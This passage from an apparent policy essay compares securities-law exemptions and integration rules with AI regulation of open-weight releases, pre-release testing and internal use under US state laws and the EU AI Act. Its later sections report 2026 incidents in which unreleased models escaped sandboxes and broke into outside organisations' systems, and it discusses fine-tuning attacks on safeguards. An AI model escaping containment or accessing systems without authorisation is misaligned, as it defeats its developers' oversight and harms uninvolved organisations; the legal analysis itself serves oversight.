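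The leak caused no known catastrophe, but even the largest LLaMA is weak by today's standards. The leak therefore shows how hard weights are to contain, but little about how dangerous a leak would be now. Weights can also leak without vetted access, since someone could steal them from a closed developer, but a closed developer doesn't have to send copies to researchers around the world.

Under securities law, when a share is transferred improperly, the company can replace a stolen certificate or refuse to register the transfer, and a court can order a refund. These remedies work because a share is only a claim on the company, which can refuse to recognise whoever holds it. A copied model works just as well without its developer's cooperation. The European Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market, but for an open model that would mean little more than taking down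 the official download page.

### Arguments for and against the exemption

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the federal exemption partly on competitive grounds in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argued that large companies can afford months of legal work before a release, but small American developers and research groups often can't. In his view, Chinese developers will benefit if American open models become slower and more expensive to release.

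Having the weights also gives users security and independence. Outside researchers can inspect a model, repeat each other's experiments and develop defences. A power company can run a model on its own computers without sending sensitive data to a supplier, and a government agency that depends on a model doesn't have to worry that the supplier will go bankrupt or change its policies. A hospital could keep using the same version for years, which matters if it has spent months checking that version's results.

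Oktenli also doubts that testing an open model before release would achieve much. Users can fine-tune the model and connect it to other tools, so a federal test might be out of date within days and still give people the impression that the government had approved the model. The alternative would be to test systems when organisations deploy them, since an AI agent with passwords and network access can do more harm than a file in a repository. The recent incidents Oktenli cites, including the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, involved closed models undergoing tests.

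Critics can accept most of these benefits and still oppose an exemption for the most dangerous models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a model's risk doesn't disappear because people can download it. Publishing the weights may make a model easier to evaluate, but it can also make the model harder to control, and the exemption becomes harder to defend as open models approach the cyber capabilities of closed ones. A closed developer can watch for suspicious use, close an account or add a filter, while an open developer can do this only on its own servers. Checking systems in use will cover companies and agencies that follow the law, but it will miss people planning crimes, because they won't submit their systems for testing.

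Oktenli's point about fine-tuning supports the critics at least as well. If users can quickly turn a model into something more dangerous, the developer has more reason to test what it could become before releasing it. The incidents with closed models are good evidence that closed developers need better containment, but they are weaker evidence about open models, which were probably less capable at the time.

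The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In December 2026, the best open models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability in June, an open model could well have the same ability by the end of the year, with nobody monitoring its use.

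Chinese competition is a strong argument for exempting an open model only if a model with similar abilities is already public. In that case, stopping an American company from publishing its model prevents little harm and may only move users to the Chinese one. The 2025 export rule applied the same logic when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. An exemption for open weights could likewise excuse models that add little to what people can already download.

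### Conditions before publication

Rule 144 controls what a buyer does after an exempt sale. Such a condition is nearly useless for open weights, so any condition meant to prevent misuse has to apply mainly before publication.

The most practical condition is to test the model after modifying it as a criminal would. OpenAI did this before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues describe how they fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. In biology, it was slightly better than existing open models, but not by enough to advance the frontier substantially.

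A legislature could make the exemption depend on such a test, with a lighter version for small developers and none for models far less capable than the best open one. Even Oktenli, who opposes mandatory testing, wants open developers to publish capability evaluations that others can repeat. The main weakness is that a model that passed in 2025 may be more dangerous in 2027, when people have better tools for getting more out of it, and nobody will be able to withdraw the public weights. Another weakness is that the testers worked for the company that wanted to publish the model, so a law would need some outside check on their results.

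Staged release delays the publication of a model's full weights. OpenAI published the smallest version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019 and the full version in November, after releasing two intermediate sizes and watching for misuse. It said then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A developer today could first offer a model through its own servers, study how people try to misuse it, and publish the weights a few months later if nothing alarming had happened. The delay resembles the Rule 144 waiting period, but its purpose would be to give companies time to fix the security flaws that the model could find. Researchers would get access some months later, and the delay would achieve much less if a competitor published a similar model in the meantime.

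Hosting platforms are the nearest equivalent to a transfer agent. Most people download models from a few large websites, and a platform could refuse to list a model without a test report or remove files that match a known dangerous version. The EU doesn't currently place its duties for AI models on platforms. The European Commission treats a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as the provider. A duty on platforms would make dangerous models harder to find and would probably stop many casual users. It would do little to stop people sharing models by torrent, as they did when LLaMA leaked, and changing a few weights would defeat a simple file match.

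Researchers have also tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Early methods trained a finished model to resist it. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack, sometimes just a different random seed, could break methods that had passed their designers' tests.

Removing dangerous material before training works better than earlier methods. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat text, over ten times as much as the earlier methods did.

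That is real progress, but the attack was cheap. Processing 300 million tokens with such a model takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which costs around $17 at $2 a chip-hour. Collecting the text would be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing, and an attacker who could do both might well train beyond 10,000 steps. The filtered models could also use dangerous information given in the prompt, so a search tool might restore some of what the filter removed. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write and repair it.

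## Integration: when separate offerings count as one

A developer usually publishes a model's weights in one step, but companies often raise money in several steps and can choose how to divide them. A company that wants to sell shares to the public without registering them could split the sale into offerings that are each small or private enough to be exempt. For example, Rule 506(b) lets a company sell to 35 people who are not accredited investors in each offering, so a company that wanted to sell to 420 of them could reach them all with twelve monthly offerings.

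Securities law deals with this through integration, which treats two or more nominally separate offerings as a single offering that must qualify for an exemption as a whole. If a court combines the twelve offerings, the company has sold to 420 non-accredited buyers under a rule that allows 35. It has therefore broken section 5, and the buyers can usually demand their money back.

Integration can also catch companies that never meant to evade anything. *Integration Under the Securities Act: Once an Exemption, Not Always* (Shapiro and Sachs, 1971) begins with the directors of an invented private company, Autotex, showing their new lawyer a plan to go public. A lawyer in that position has to review the company's recent private sales, because they might be counted as part of the public offering and lose their exemption.

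### The five factors

The idea of integration dates from 1933, but the best-known test comes from SEC guidance of the early 1960s. The SEC's *Facilitating Capital Formation and Expanding Investment Opportunities by Improving Access to Capital* (2021) lists its five questions:

- Are the offerings part of a single plan of financing?
- Do they involve the same class of security?
- Do they take place at about the same time?
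- Do buyers pay in the same form, such as cash?
- Do they have the same general purpose?

To see how the test worked, take an invented company that makes water pumps. In February 2019 its board approves a plan to raise $12 million to build a factory and hire a sales team. It sells shares in three stages:

| Stage | Dates in 2019 | Amount | Exemption | Buyers | Security | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
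| First | March 1–20 | $3 million | Rule 506(b), no advertising | 30 non-accredited | Common shares | Factory |
| Second | April 25–May 10 | $3 million | Rule 506(b), no advertising | 30 other non-accredited | Common shares | Factory |
| Third | June 17–July 31 | $6 million | Rule 506(c), advertised | 40 accredited | Preferred shares | Sales team |

Each stage meets the conditions of its own exemption. The five factors give these answers when a lawyer compares the stages:

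| Factor | First and second stages | Second and third stages |
|---|---|---|
| Single plan | Yes, the board approved both together | Yes, for the same reason |
| Same class | Yes | No |
| Same time | Yes, 36 days apart | Probably, 38 days apart |
| Same form of payment | Yes, cash | Yes, cash |
| Same purpose | Yes | Arguable: different projects, but both part of one expansion |

The first two stages are clearly one offering, and its 60 non-accredited buyers exceed the limit of 35. The third stage is harder to classify. If it belongs with the others, the combined offering fails Rule 506(b) because the company advertised, and fails Rule 506(c) because some buyers were not accredited. If it stands alone, the $6 million raise remains exempt. The test gave its factors no fixed weights, so even a careful lawyer could not have told the company how a court would rule.

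The law firm Geraci made this complaint to the SEC in 2020, but a committee of securities lawyers in Maryland said it knew of no significant problems in applying the five factors.

Companies could avoid the test by waiting. From 1982, Regulation D had a safe harbor for sales made more than six months before an offering began or more than six months after it ended. The pump company could have finished its first stage on March 20, started the second in late September and the third in April 2020. This schedule would have been legally safe, but the company would have had only a quarter of its money for the first six months.

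### Rule 152

In November 2020, the SEC adopted Rule 152, which replaced the five factors when it took effect on March 15, 2021. Under the rule's general principle, offerings remain separate if the company can show that each one is registered or qualifies for an exemption on its own facts.

Under exemptions that forbid advertising, such as Rule 506(b), the company must also reasonably believe, for each buyer, that it either did not find the buyer through advertising or had a "substantive relationship" with the buyer before the offering began. A relationship is substantive if the company, or someone acting for it such as a broker, has enough information to evaluate the buyer's finances and experience, and does evaluate them. The SEC does not think that having the buyer tick a box is enough by itself.

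A company can skip this analysis if it fits one of four safe harbors:

- More than 30 days separate the two offerings. If an unadvertised offering follows an advertised one, the condition about how the company found its buyers still applies.
- One of the offerings is an employee share plan or an offshore sale under Regulation S.
- A registered offering follows a completed private one. It can start immediately if the company did not advertise the private offering, or advertised it but sold only to institutions. Otherwise the company must wait 30 days.
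- An exempt offering that allows advertising follows any completed offering, with no wait.

As in Regulation S and Regulation D, none of this protects a "plan or scheme to evade" registration. The SEC's draft applied that exclusion only to the safe harbors. The Maryland committee suggested extending it to the whole rule, and the SEC did so.

The SEC also saw that a 30-day gap would permit the monthly offerings described above. It therefore limited Rule 506(b) sales to 35 non-accredited buyers in any 90 days, across all of a company's offerings under that rule. This lowers the maximum number of such buyers from 420 a year to about 140, still roughly twice what the six-month gap allowed.

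### The pump company under Rule 152

If the company repeated its financing on the same dates in 2027, the first two stages would no longer count as one offering, because they are more than 30 days apart. But the company would still break the new limit by selling to 60 non-accredited buyers within 90 days. To comply, it could admit only five such buyers to the second stage, or postpone that stage until June 18, when the last March purchases would fall outside the 90 days.

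The company can start advertising the third stage the day after the second ends, whatever the class of shares or the purpose of the money. Even with the postponement, it could raise the full $12 million by mid-August, less than six months after it began. Under the old safe harbor, it would have needed more than a year.

The order of the stages now matters more than it did. If the company advertised first and then sold without advertising to non-accredited buyers, it would have to show that the earlier advertisements had not attracted those buyers, or that it already knew them well. It would not have to show this if it made the unadvertised sales first.

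The board's plan also matters much less under Rule 152. It was strong evidence against the company under the five factors, but now it is mainly relevant as possible evidence of a scheme to evade registration. The financing is probably not such a scheme, since the non-accredited buyers must have financial experience and receive extra disclosure, and only accredited investors can buy in the advertised stage. Still, the company would have postponed its second stage purely to get around the limit of 35, and Rule 152 doesn't specify how much planning of that kind is acceptable.

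### Telegram's token sale

The largest test of a divided offering in recent years involved Telegram, the company behind a messaging app with about 300 million monthly users. The app had no revenue, and its co-founder Pavel Durov had paid for nearly all of it himself. In 2018 Telegram raised money by selling rights to a planned cryptocurrency called the Gram. Castel (2020), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Telegram Group Inc*, the federal judge's opinion in the case that followed, describes two rounds of sales:

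| | First round (January–February 2018) | Second round (February–March 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $850 million | $850 million |
| Buyers | 81 | 94 |
| Grams sold | About 2.25 billion | About 700 million |
| Price per Gram | About $0.38 | About $1.33 |
| Limit on resale after launch | A quarter free after 3, 6, 12 and 18 months | None |

Telegram claimed an exemption under Rule 506(c) for both rounds. The buyers were venture capital firms, similar entities and wealthy individuals. They would receive their Grams when Telegram launched the blockchain, a shared digital ledger on which people would trade Grams. Telegram planned to launch it by the end of October 2019, but that month the SEC sued to stop the delivery.

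Telegram argued that there were two separate sets of transactions. It said that the purchase agreements were securities but the exemption covered them. It said that the later delivery and resale of Grams fell outside securities law, because by then people could use Grams as money, which would make them a commodity like any other currency.

Castel rejected this division. He applied the Supreme Court's 1946 *Howey* test, under which a security can be any "contract, transaction or scheme" in which people invest in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. He found that the sales and the expected resales to the public were "part of a single scheme", and he judged that scheme as of 2018, when the buyers committed their money.

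The prices were important evidence. Telegram's pricing formula put a Gram at about $3.62 at launch, which would give second-round buyers a gain of 172% and first-round buyers 852%. A planned foundation could buy Grams back if the market price fell to $1.81, half the launch price, at which a second-round buyer would still be 36% ahead. Second-round buyers would have three months to sell before any first-round buyer could, which gave them a reason to sell quickly. Castel concluded that Telegram could not have raised $1.7 billion without the prospect of resale.

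The limits on resale did not help Telegram either. A waiting period counts in a buyer's favor under Rule 144, but Castel concluded from Telegram's lockups that the buyers wanted a profit. Nobody who wanted Grams to spend, he reasoned, would agree to freeze millions of dollars for up to 18 months. Each buyer had also promised in writing that they were not buying to resell, but Castel said the promise "rings hollow" given how Telegram had designed the sale.

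He considered the 175 buyers underwriters, "mere conduits to the general public". Their ability to fend for themselves was not enough, in his view, because they would resell the Grams. On March 24, 2020, he issued a preliminary injunction against the delivery. He found that the SEC was likely to win, but this was not a final judgment.

Telegram then asked to deliver Grams to its non-American buyers, who had supplied about three-quarters of the money. WilmerHale's *Court Sides with SEC in Blocking Distribution of Telegram's Grams* (2020) explains that Telegram thought sales by a foreign company to foreigners abroad were outside American securities law. On April 1 Castel refused, noting that Telegram had not objected to the form of the injunction earlier. Because he treated the whole scheme as the security, he also gave weight to the likelihood that later resales would reach Americans. Telegram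 gave up the project in May. In June it settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations, agreeing to return more than $1.2 billion to the buyers and pay an $18.5 million penalty.

Castel combined the private sale with the public resale, without using the five factors. Combining the two rounds would have made little difference because Telegram had claimed the same exemption for both. The last sale came about 19 months before the planned delivery, a far longer gap than any integration safe harbor has ever required, so a rule based only on dates would have treated the two as unconnected.

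The SEC may create a lawful route for some projects of this kind. On August 18, 2026, it proposed rules that would exempt some offerings and let some projects eventually stop being subject to securities law altogether, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions*. The rules would also support secondary trading and override state authority, according to Alois (2026) in *Regulation Crypto Assets*. Telegram had argued that Grams would stop being subject to securities law at launch. Under the proposal, a project could make a similar transition by meeting conditions set in advance.

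### Many investors behind one shareholder

A company can also stay outside the rules by making many investors count as one. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a company to publish regular accounts once it has enough shareholders and assets, even if it has never sold shares to the public. In 2011 the shareholder limit was 500 "holders of record", meaning the names on the company's own register.

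Facebook was approaching that limit in January 2011, when the investment bank Goldman Sachs invested in it. Goldman also offered its richest clients up to $1.5 billion of Facebook shares through a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one investment. The clients would own interests in the vehicle, and only the vehicle would appear on Facebook's register. Fortune's *What does Goldman's investment in Facebook mean* (2011) noted that the vehicle could be pooling money from thousands of clients and still count as one investor. In a critical comment to Knowledge at Wharton, the finance professor David Wessels said that this "might follow the letter of the law".

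Mondaq's *Pre-Public Funding of Portfolio Companies* points out that when a broker holds shares in its own name for thousands of customers, those customers also count as one holder, a result the SEC itself had called an anomaly. Under the rules' purpose test, McKinney (2011) explains, the investors behind a vehicle count individually if the company knows, or has reason to know, that someone chose this form of ownership "primarily to circumvent" the limit. The word "primarily" makes that hard to prove, because a vehicle also spares a company from dealing with hundreds of small shareholders.

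The SEC began asking questions, but heavy press coverage changed the deal first. The coverage would have made it hard for Goldman to show that it had not advertised the offer, so Goldman withdrew it from American clients and sold $1 billion of shares to clients abroad. The vehicle didn't keep Facebook private for long, and the company went public in May 2012. Ventura Capital Journal's *The “Facebook Problem,” Secondary Market Trading and the 500 Shareholder Rule* argues that Facebook would have passed 500 holders sooner or later because it was also giving shares to employees.

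A month earlier, Congress had raised the limit to 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited, and stopped counting employees who receive shares as pay. But an investment vehicle still normally counts as one holder, however many investors it has. A company with 100 vehicles on its register, each with 99 investors, has 9,900 investors but only 100 holders of record.

### Timing rules or purpose tests

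Some critics would get rid of integration entirely. The law professor Rutheford Campbell argued for this in *The Overwhelming Case for Elimination of the Integration Doctrine* (Kentucky Law Journal, 2000). Twenty years later he told the SEC that the doctrine "drives up offering costs and provides no protection for investors", and that it hurts small companies most. Cohn (2015), in *Keep Securities Reform Moving*, reaches nearly the same conclusion, arguing that developing companies often need several rounds of funding.

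This is a serious argument. Investors in a new company often want to see results before they invest more, so honest companies have good reasons to raise money in stages. If each stage meets the conditions of an exemption, every buyer has the protection that the SEC considered sufficient for that kind of sale. Treating the stages as one offering afterwards gives buyers no more information, but it may let them demand refunds large enough to ruin the company.

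The argument fails when an exemption depends on a total. A limit of 35 buyers means very little if a company can restart the count whenever it likes, so the law needs a rule for which sales to add together. That rule could be narrow, like the SEC's 90-day limit on non-accredited buyers, which applies whether or not the offerings are integrated and doesn't require anyone to study the company's motives.

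Opponents of Rule 152 thought it gave Campbell most of what he wanted. The Consumer Federation of America told the SEC that the original goal, preventing companies from splitting related sales to avoid registration, "is gone" if each piece only has to satisfy its own exemption. The Maryland committee wanted the SEC to decide whether two offerings were really one before asking whether the combined offering was exempt. The committee had a point, because each piece of a divided offering will usually look exempt on its own. The association of state securities regulators feared that a 30-day gap would make integration a "nullity", and several commenters asked for 90 days instead.

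The SEC answered that information now spreads so fast that the effect of an earlier offer should fade within 30 days. That is plausible for a listed company, but the Consumer Federation replied that news of small private companies doesn't travel any faster than it used to. The SEC also pointed out that the median Regulation D offering between 2009 and 2019 raised $1.5 million, so most of these companies would not be suitable for a registered offering anyway. This shows that Rule 152 is unlikely to empty the public markets, but it is weaker evidence about abuse, which may be concentrated in a few very large deals such as Telegram's, at more than 1,100 times the median.

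CrowdCheck, a firm that helps companies with online offerings, preferred to abolish integration and rely on general principles against evasion. The Telegram case shows that this approach is flexible but slow. Castel could look past the dates and contracts to what the sale was for, but the SEC, which had contacted Telegram by early February 2018, did not win an injunction until March 2020. By January 2020 Telegram had spent $405 million of the buyers' money. The injunction could still protect the public because Telegram had not delivered the Grams. If the buyers had already resold them, a court would have had to trace the members of the public who bought them and try to recover their money.

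Timing rules work best for honest companies that need to plan, and running totals work well against companies that split an offering into countable pieces. Neither would have stopped Telegram, since Rule 506(c) does not limit the number of accredited buyers or the amount raised. A law that exempts the first step of a longer process therefore also needs a purpose test. By inference, AI law could use running totals when a developer splits a training run into parts, and a purpose test when a model passes from evaluation into ordinary use. A purpose test is much more useful if the regulator learns of the plan before the last step. One commenter on Rule 152, John Clarke, suggested replacing the integration framework with a filing that lists all of a company's past and current offerings, which would at least let the SEC see the pieces together. The SEC did not adopt the idea, but it may return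 to the subject, since *SEC Reg Flex Agenda Hints at Atkins’ Deregulatory Rulemaking Priorities* reports that the SEC's 2026 agenda includes updating the routes for exempt offerings.

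## Testing and internal use before release

Rule 152 lets a company move from one exempt offering to the next without counting them as a single offering. A developer also takes a frontier model through several stages before releasing it to the public. It trains and tests the model, lets its own staff use it and may give a few partners access, but the main duties in most AI laws begin only at release.

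That is a poor starting point because models can do harm before release. They can write code, do research and act on computer networks while still inside the company. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company could also keep a model to itself permanently. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses Google's Gemini models, made the company's data centres more efficient and improved the training of Gemini itself.

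Safety researchers worry particularly about companies using AI models to build new ones. If each model speeds up work on the next, abilities might grow faster than anyone can check them, perhaps without any public release. A model doing this work may also need access to the company's source code, computing clusters and security systems, access that few companies would give a customer.

Developers have good reasons to want few rules at this stage. They find dangerous abilities through testing, and a law that made testing expensive could lead them to test less. A model can change from week to week during development, so a public report might be out of date the day it appeared. It could also reveal to competitors what the company was working on. A developer can normally switch off a model that runs only on its own computers. These arguments are strong for a month of tests, but much weaker for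 half a year in which hundreds of engineers use the model for their ordinary work.

### What counts as deployment

The New York State Senate's first version of the RAISE Act treated a developer's own use of a frontier model as deployment, except for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with the law. Before deploying a model, a large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not have deployed the model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. These conditions would have applied before the company's engineers used a new model for everyday work.

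The exceptions covered using a model to evaluate "other frontier models", but they covered development only of "the frontier model" itself. Under a literal reading, a company could have used an unreleased model to test its successor without that use counting as deployment, but using it to build the successor would have counted. The drafters may not have intended this distinction, but it would have brought automated AI research within the law's scope.

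California had considered a similar rule. *SB 1047*, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned a developer from using its own model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. The ban would have applied only if there was an unreasonable risk.

When Governor Hochul signed New York's first version in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The rewritten law fixed this by adopting California's wording, which does not count use as deployment. The definitions compare as follows:

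| Text | Developer's own use | Supply to third parties | Excluded purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first version | Deployment | Deployment, if foreseeable | Training or developing the model; evaluating it or other frontier models; legal compliance |
| California, and New York as rewritten | Not deployment | Deployment | Mainly developing or evaluating the model |
| Illinois, as enacted | Not deployment | Deployment | Mainly researching, developing or evaluating the model |

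The Illinois General Assembly kept the bill's word "researching" in the enacted law. The word covers only research about the model. A drug company that receives an unreleased model to look for new antibiotics is researching antibiotics, so the developer has deployed the model. But if a software company receives it for a six-month pilot to "research" how well it handles customer complaints, the developer has an argument that this isn't deployment. In California, the developer would have to call the pilot an evaluation, and that argument might also succeed.

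Some internal uses also affect outsiders directly. If customers chat with a model on the company's website, the company has presumably made it available to them. The company has not done so if its employees use the model to draft every reply and then send it themselves, although the customers may read the same words. The laws don't define "third party", so it is unclear whether giving a model to a subsidiary counts as deploying it. A company's affiliates count towards the $500 million revenue limit, which suggests treating the group as one company. On that reading, a very large group could use an unreleased model in all its businesses without deploying it.

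### What large developers owe for internal use

All three state laws partly fill this gap with separate duties for large frontier developers. A developer's published framework must cover how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The New York State Senate's rewritten text requires the framework to describe all this "in detail", a phrase missing from the other two laws. None of the three laws defines "extensively", so each company can largely decide when internal use requires a review.

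Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, according to the text in AGORA. In New York, a developer needs the state office's agreement to use a different schedule, and the Illinois wording suggests that developers there need their agency's agreement too. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws.

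These duties are useful because they apply to models that never go on sale. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment" without setting how often the developer must assess a model, so the summaries depend on the developer's own framework. Illinois has a further gap in 2027, when developers must send summaries but do not yet need a framework. The public learns nothing about a particular internal model until the developer deploys it and publishes a transparency report.

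A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue does not have to provide a framework or summaries. It must report critical safety incidents and must not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it can otherwise use an unreleased model as widely as it likes.

### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act never mentions internal deployment by name. Pistillo finds four possible ways to cover it in Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope. Suppose an American company lets its engineers in Dublin use an unreleased coding agent. The Act might apply for any of these reasons:

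- The company has "put into service" an AI system, because the definition includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU.
- The company has placed the system on the market, because it supplied it for use in the course of a commercial activity, which need not involve a sale.
- The engineers or their employer are "deployers" in the EU, since a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority.
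- The engineers use the system's output in the EU, even if the system itself runs in California.

Pistillo doubts the argument from market placement. It strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would leave very little difference between that and putting a system into service. The argument from putting into service fits the text much better, because the definition expressly includes the provider's "own use".

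However, all four arguments are about systems, and bringing an internal coding agent within the Act's scope as a system would achieve little by itself. The heavy duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, and writing code isn't normally one. The duties to evaluate a frontier model and reduce its systemic risks apply to models, and the Act's text on models supports Pistillo's position less. Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

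Pistillo's best answer comes from Recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs an interface, tools and permissions to do much useful work, so almost any serious internal use involves a system. Pistillo also argues that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover a company's specialised internal systems but not its general-purpose ones, which are usually more capable and potentially more dangerous.

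This argument depends heavily on a recital. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of the scientific research exemption because a recital can't override an article, and opponents could make the same objection to this argument. Article 2 mentions "putting into service" for systems but not for models, and the omission looks deliberate. Pistillo could reply that Recital 97 only explains what market placement means for a model inside a system. Both readings are reasonable, and Pistillo accepts that the question is still open.

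The European Commission's guidelines give Pistillo some support, since they list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of market placement. But Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Providers of systemic-risk models can't rely on that exemption, so it would not help most frontier developers.

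### Where exempt testing ends

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo thinks this fits well with Article 2(1). The exemption ends when the company first deploys the resulting system, internally or externally. It is less clear whether the exemption covers all earlier work, from planning to training and fine-tuning.

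The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. A bank is testing in real-world conditions if it tries a new credit-scoring system on actual applicants, but not if it uses invented ones. This distinction assumes that the tester decides where the test takes place.

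The duties for systemic-risk models can also apply before release. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also agree to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. A company that plans to release a model in December therefore can't safely wait until November to start assessing its risks. But the Code can't extend the Act, and lawyers can argue that Article 2(8) still exempts the testing itself from the Act.

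### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that the models acted without human direction. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organisations. Around the start of September, it emerged that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website.

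These incidents weaken one of the main arguments for light rules on testing, which is that the developer can contain the model. An exemption for sandbox tests is reasonable if the sandbox works. In July, a sandbox failed, and four organisations that had not agreed to take part in the test had to deal with the consequences.

### The dispute over the testing exemption

Whether the EU can act against the two companies depends largely on Article 2(8). Lawyers who think the Act doesn't apply argue that the companies were testing unreleased models, and that the Act exempts testing before release. They also argue that the escapes were accidents, so it would be odd to call them real-world tests, and that the companies did not supply a model to the organisations their agents broke into.

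The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. This goes further than Pistillo's reading, under which tests before internal deployment are still exempt. The Commission's case would be much stronger if staff were already using the same models for ordinary work when the agents escaped. If the models had only been used in tests, treating those tests as placing the models on the market would leave Article 2(8) with little to exempt.

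Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that a promise to assess cases individually was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. If the exemption turns out to cover escaped models, he thinks the EU will have to update the Act, because the risk begins as soon as the technology exists, even if the public can't buy it yet.

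Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, thinks the existing text is enough. Uuk told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. This reading is more sensible and fits the Act's refusal to exempt real-world testing. But it relies more on the exemption's purpose than on its wording, since the definition of real-world testing seems to describe a planned trial.

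Another approach would be to focus on what the companies did before the escapes. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then ask whether each company had properly assessed the danger of an escape, without treating the attack itself as a product on the market. This fits the idea of assessing risk throughout a model's life, but legal experts questioned it too, because both incidents happened during testing. The Commission would probably have a stronger case if the company later released the model in the EU, because the escape would then be evidence about a model the Act clearly covers.

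The inquiry began with documents that both companies provided voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that requests to leading providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security topics included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Stanciuc reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

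As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of either company. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly in December, although the decision could be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### The incidents under the state definitions

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force when the agents escaped. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, so the legislature had settled its wording before OpenAI's disclosure. But all three laws define a critical safety incident the same way, and they would be hard to apply to these cases even if the models passed 10^26 operations.

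Loss of control and unauthorized access to a model's weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and no report suggests that either escape hurt anyone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. However, nothing reported about the July attacks comes close to the definition's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

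The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception has to show materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably wouldn't apply to a test of hacking skills. But leaving a sandbox, while it gets around a control, doesn't necessarily involve deception, and OpenAI could argue that the attack did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. The developer decides first whether it has to report, and it could therefore argue in good faith that nothing here qualified.

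New York's first version would have been much harder to avoid. Its "safety incidents" included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. Neither required an injury, but the event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Agents that leave a sandbox and break into another company's systems seem to fit this definition well. A large developer would have had 72 hours to report such an incident to the state.

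The injury requirement keeps the state from receiving a report every time an agent deletes the wrong file, but it also removes the duty to report near misses, which are often a regulator's best warning. Under the current laws, the state may learn about an escape from the next quarterly summary, up to three months later, if the developer's assessment covers it. The state's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, but this doesn't help when the event doesn't count as an incident.

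### One model from training to release

To see how the steps fit together, take an invented developer with annual revenue of $2 billion and offices in San Francisco, New York and Dublin. In 2028, when the Illinois framework duty will also be in force, it trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. This is when the laws attach:

| Date in 2028 | Step | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10 | Training begins | Framework, incident reports and a New York disclosure statement | Mostly exempt under Article 2(8) |
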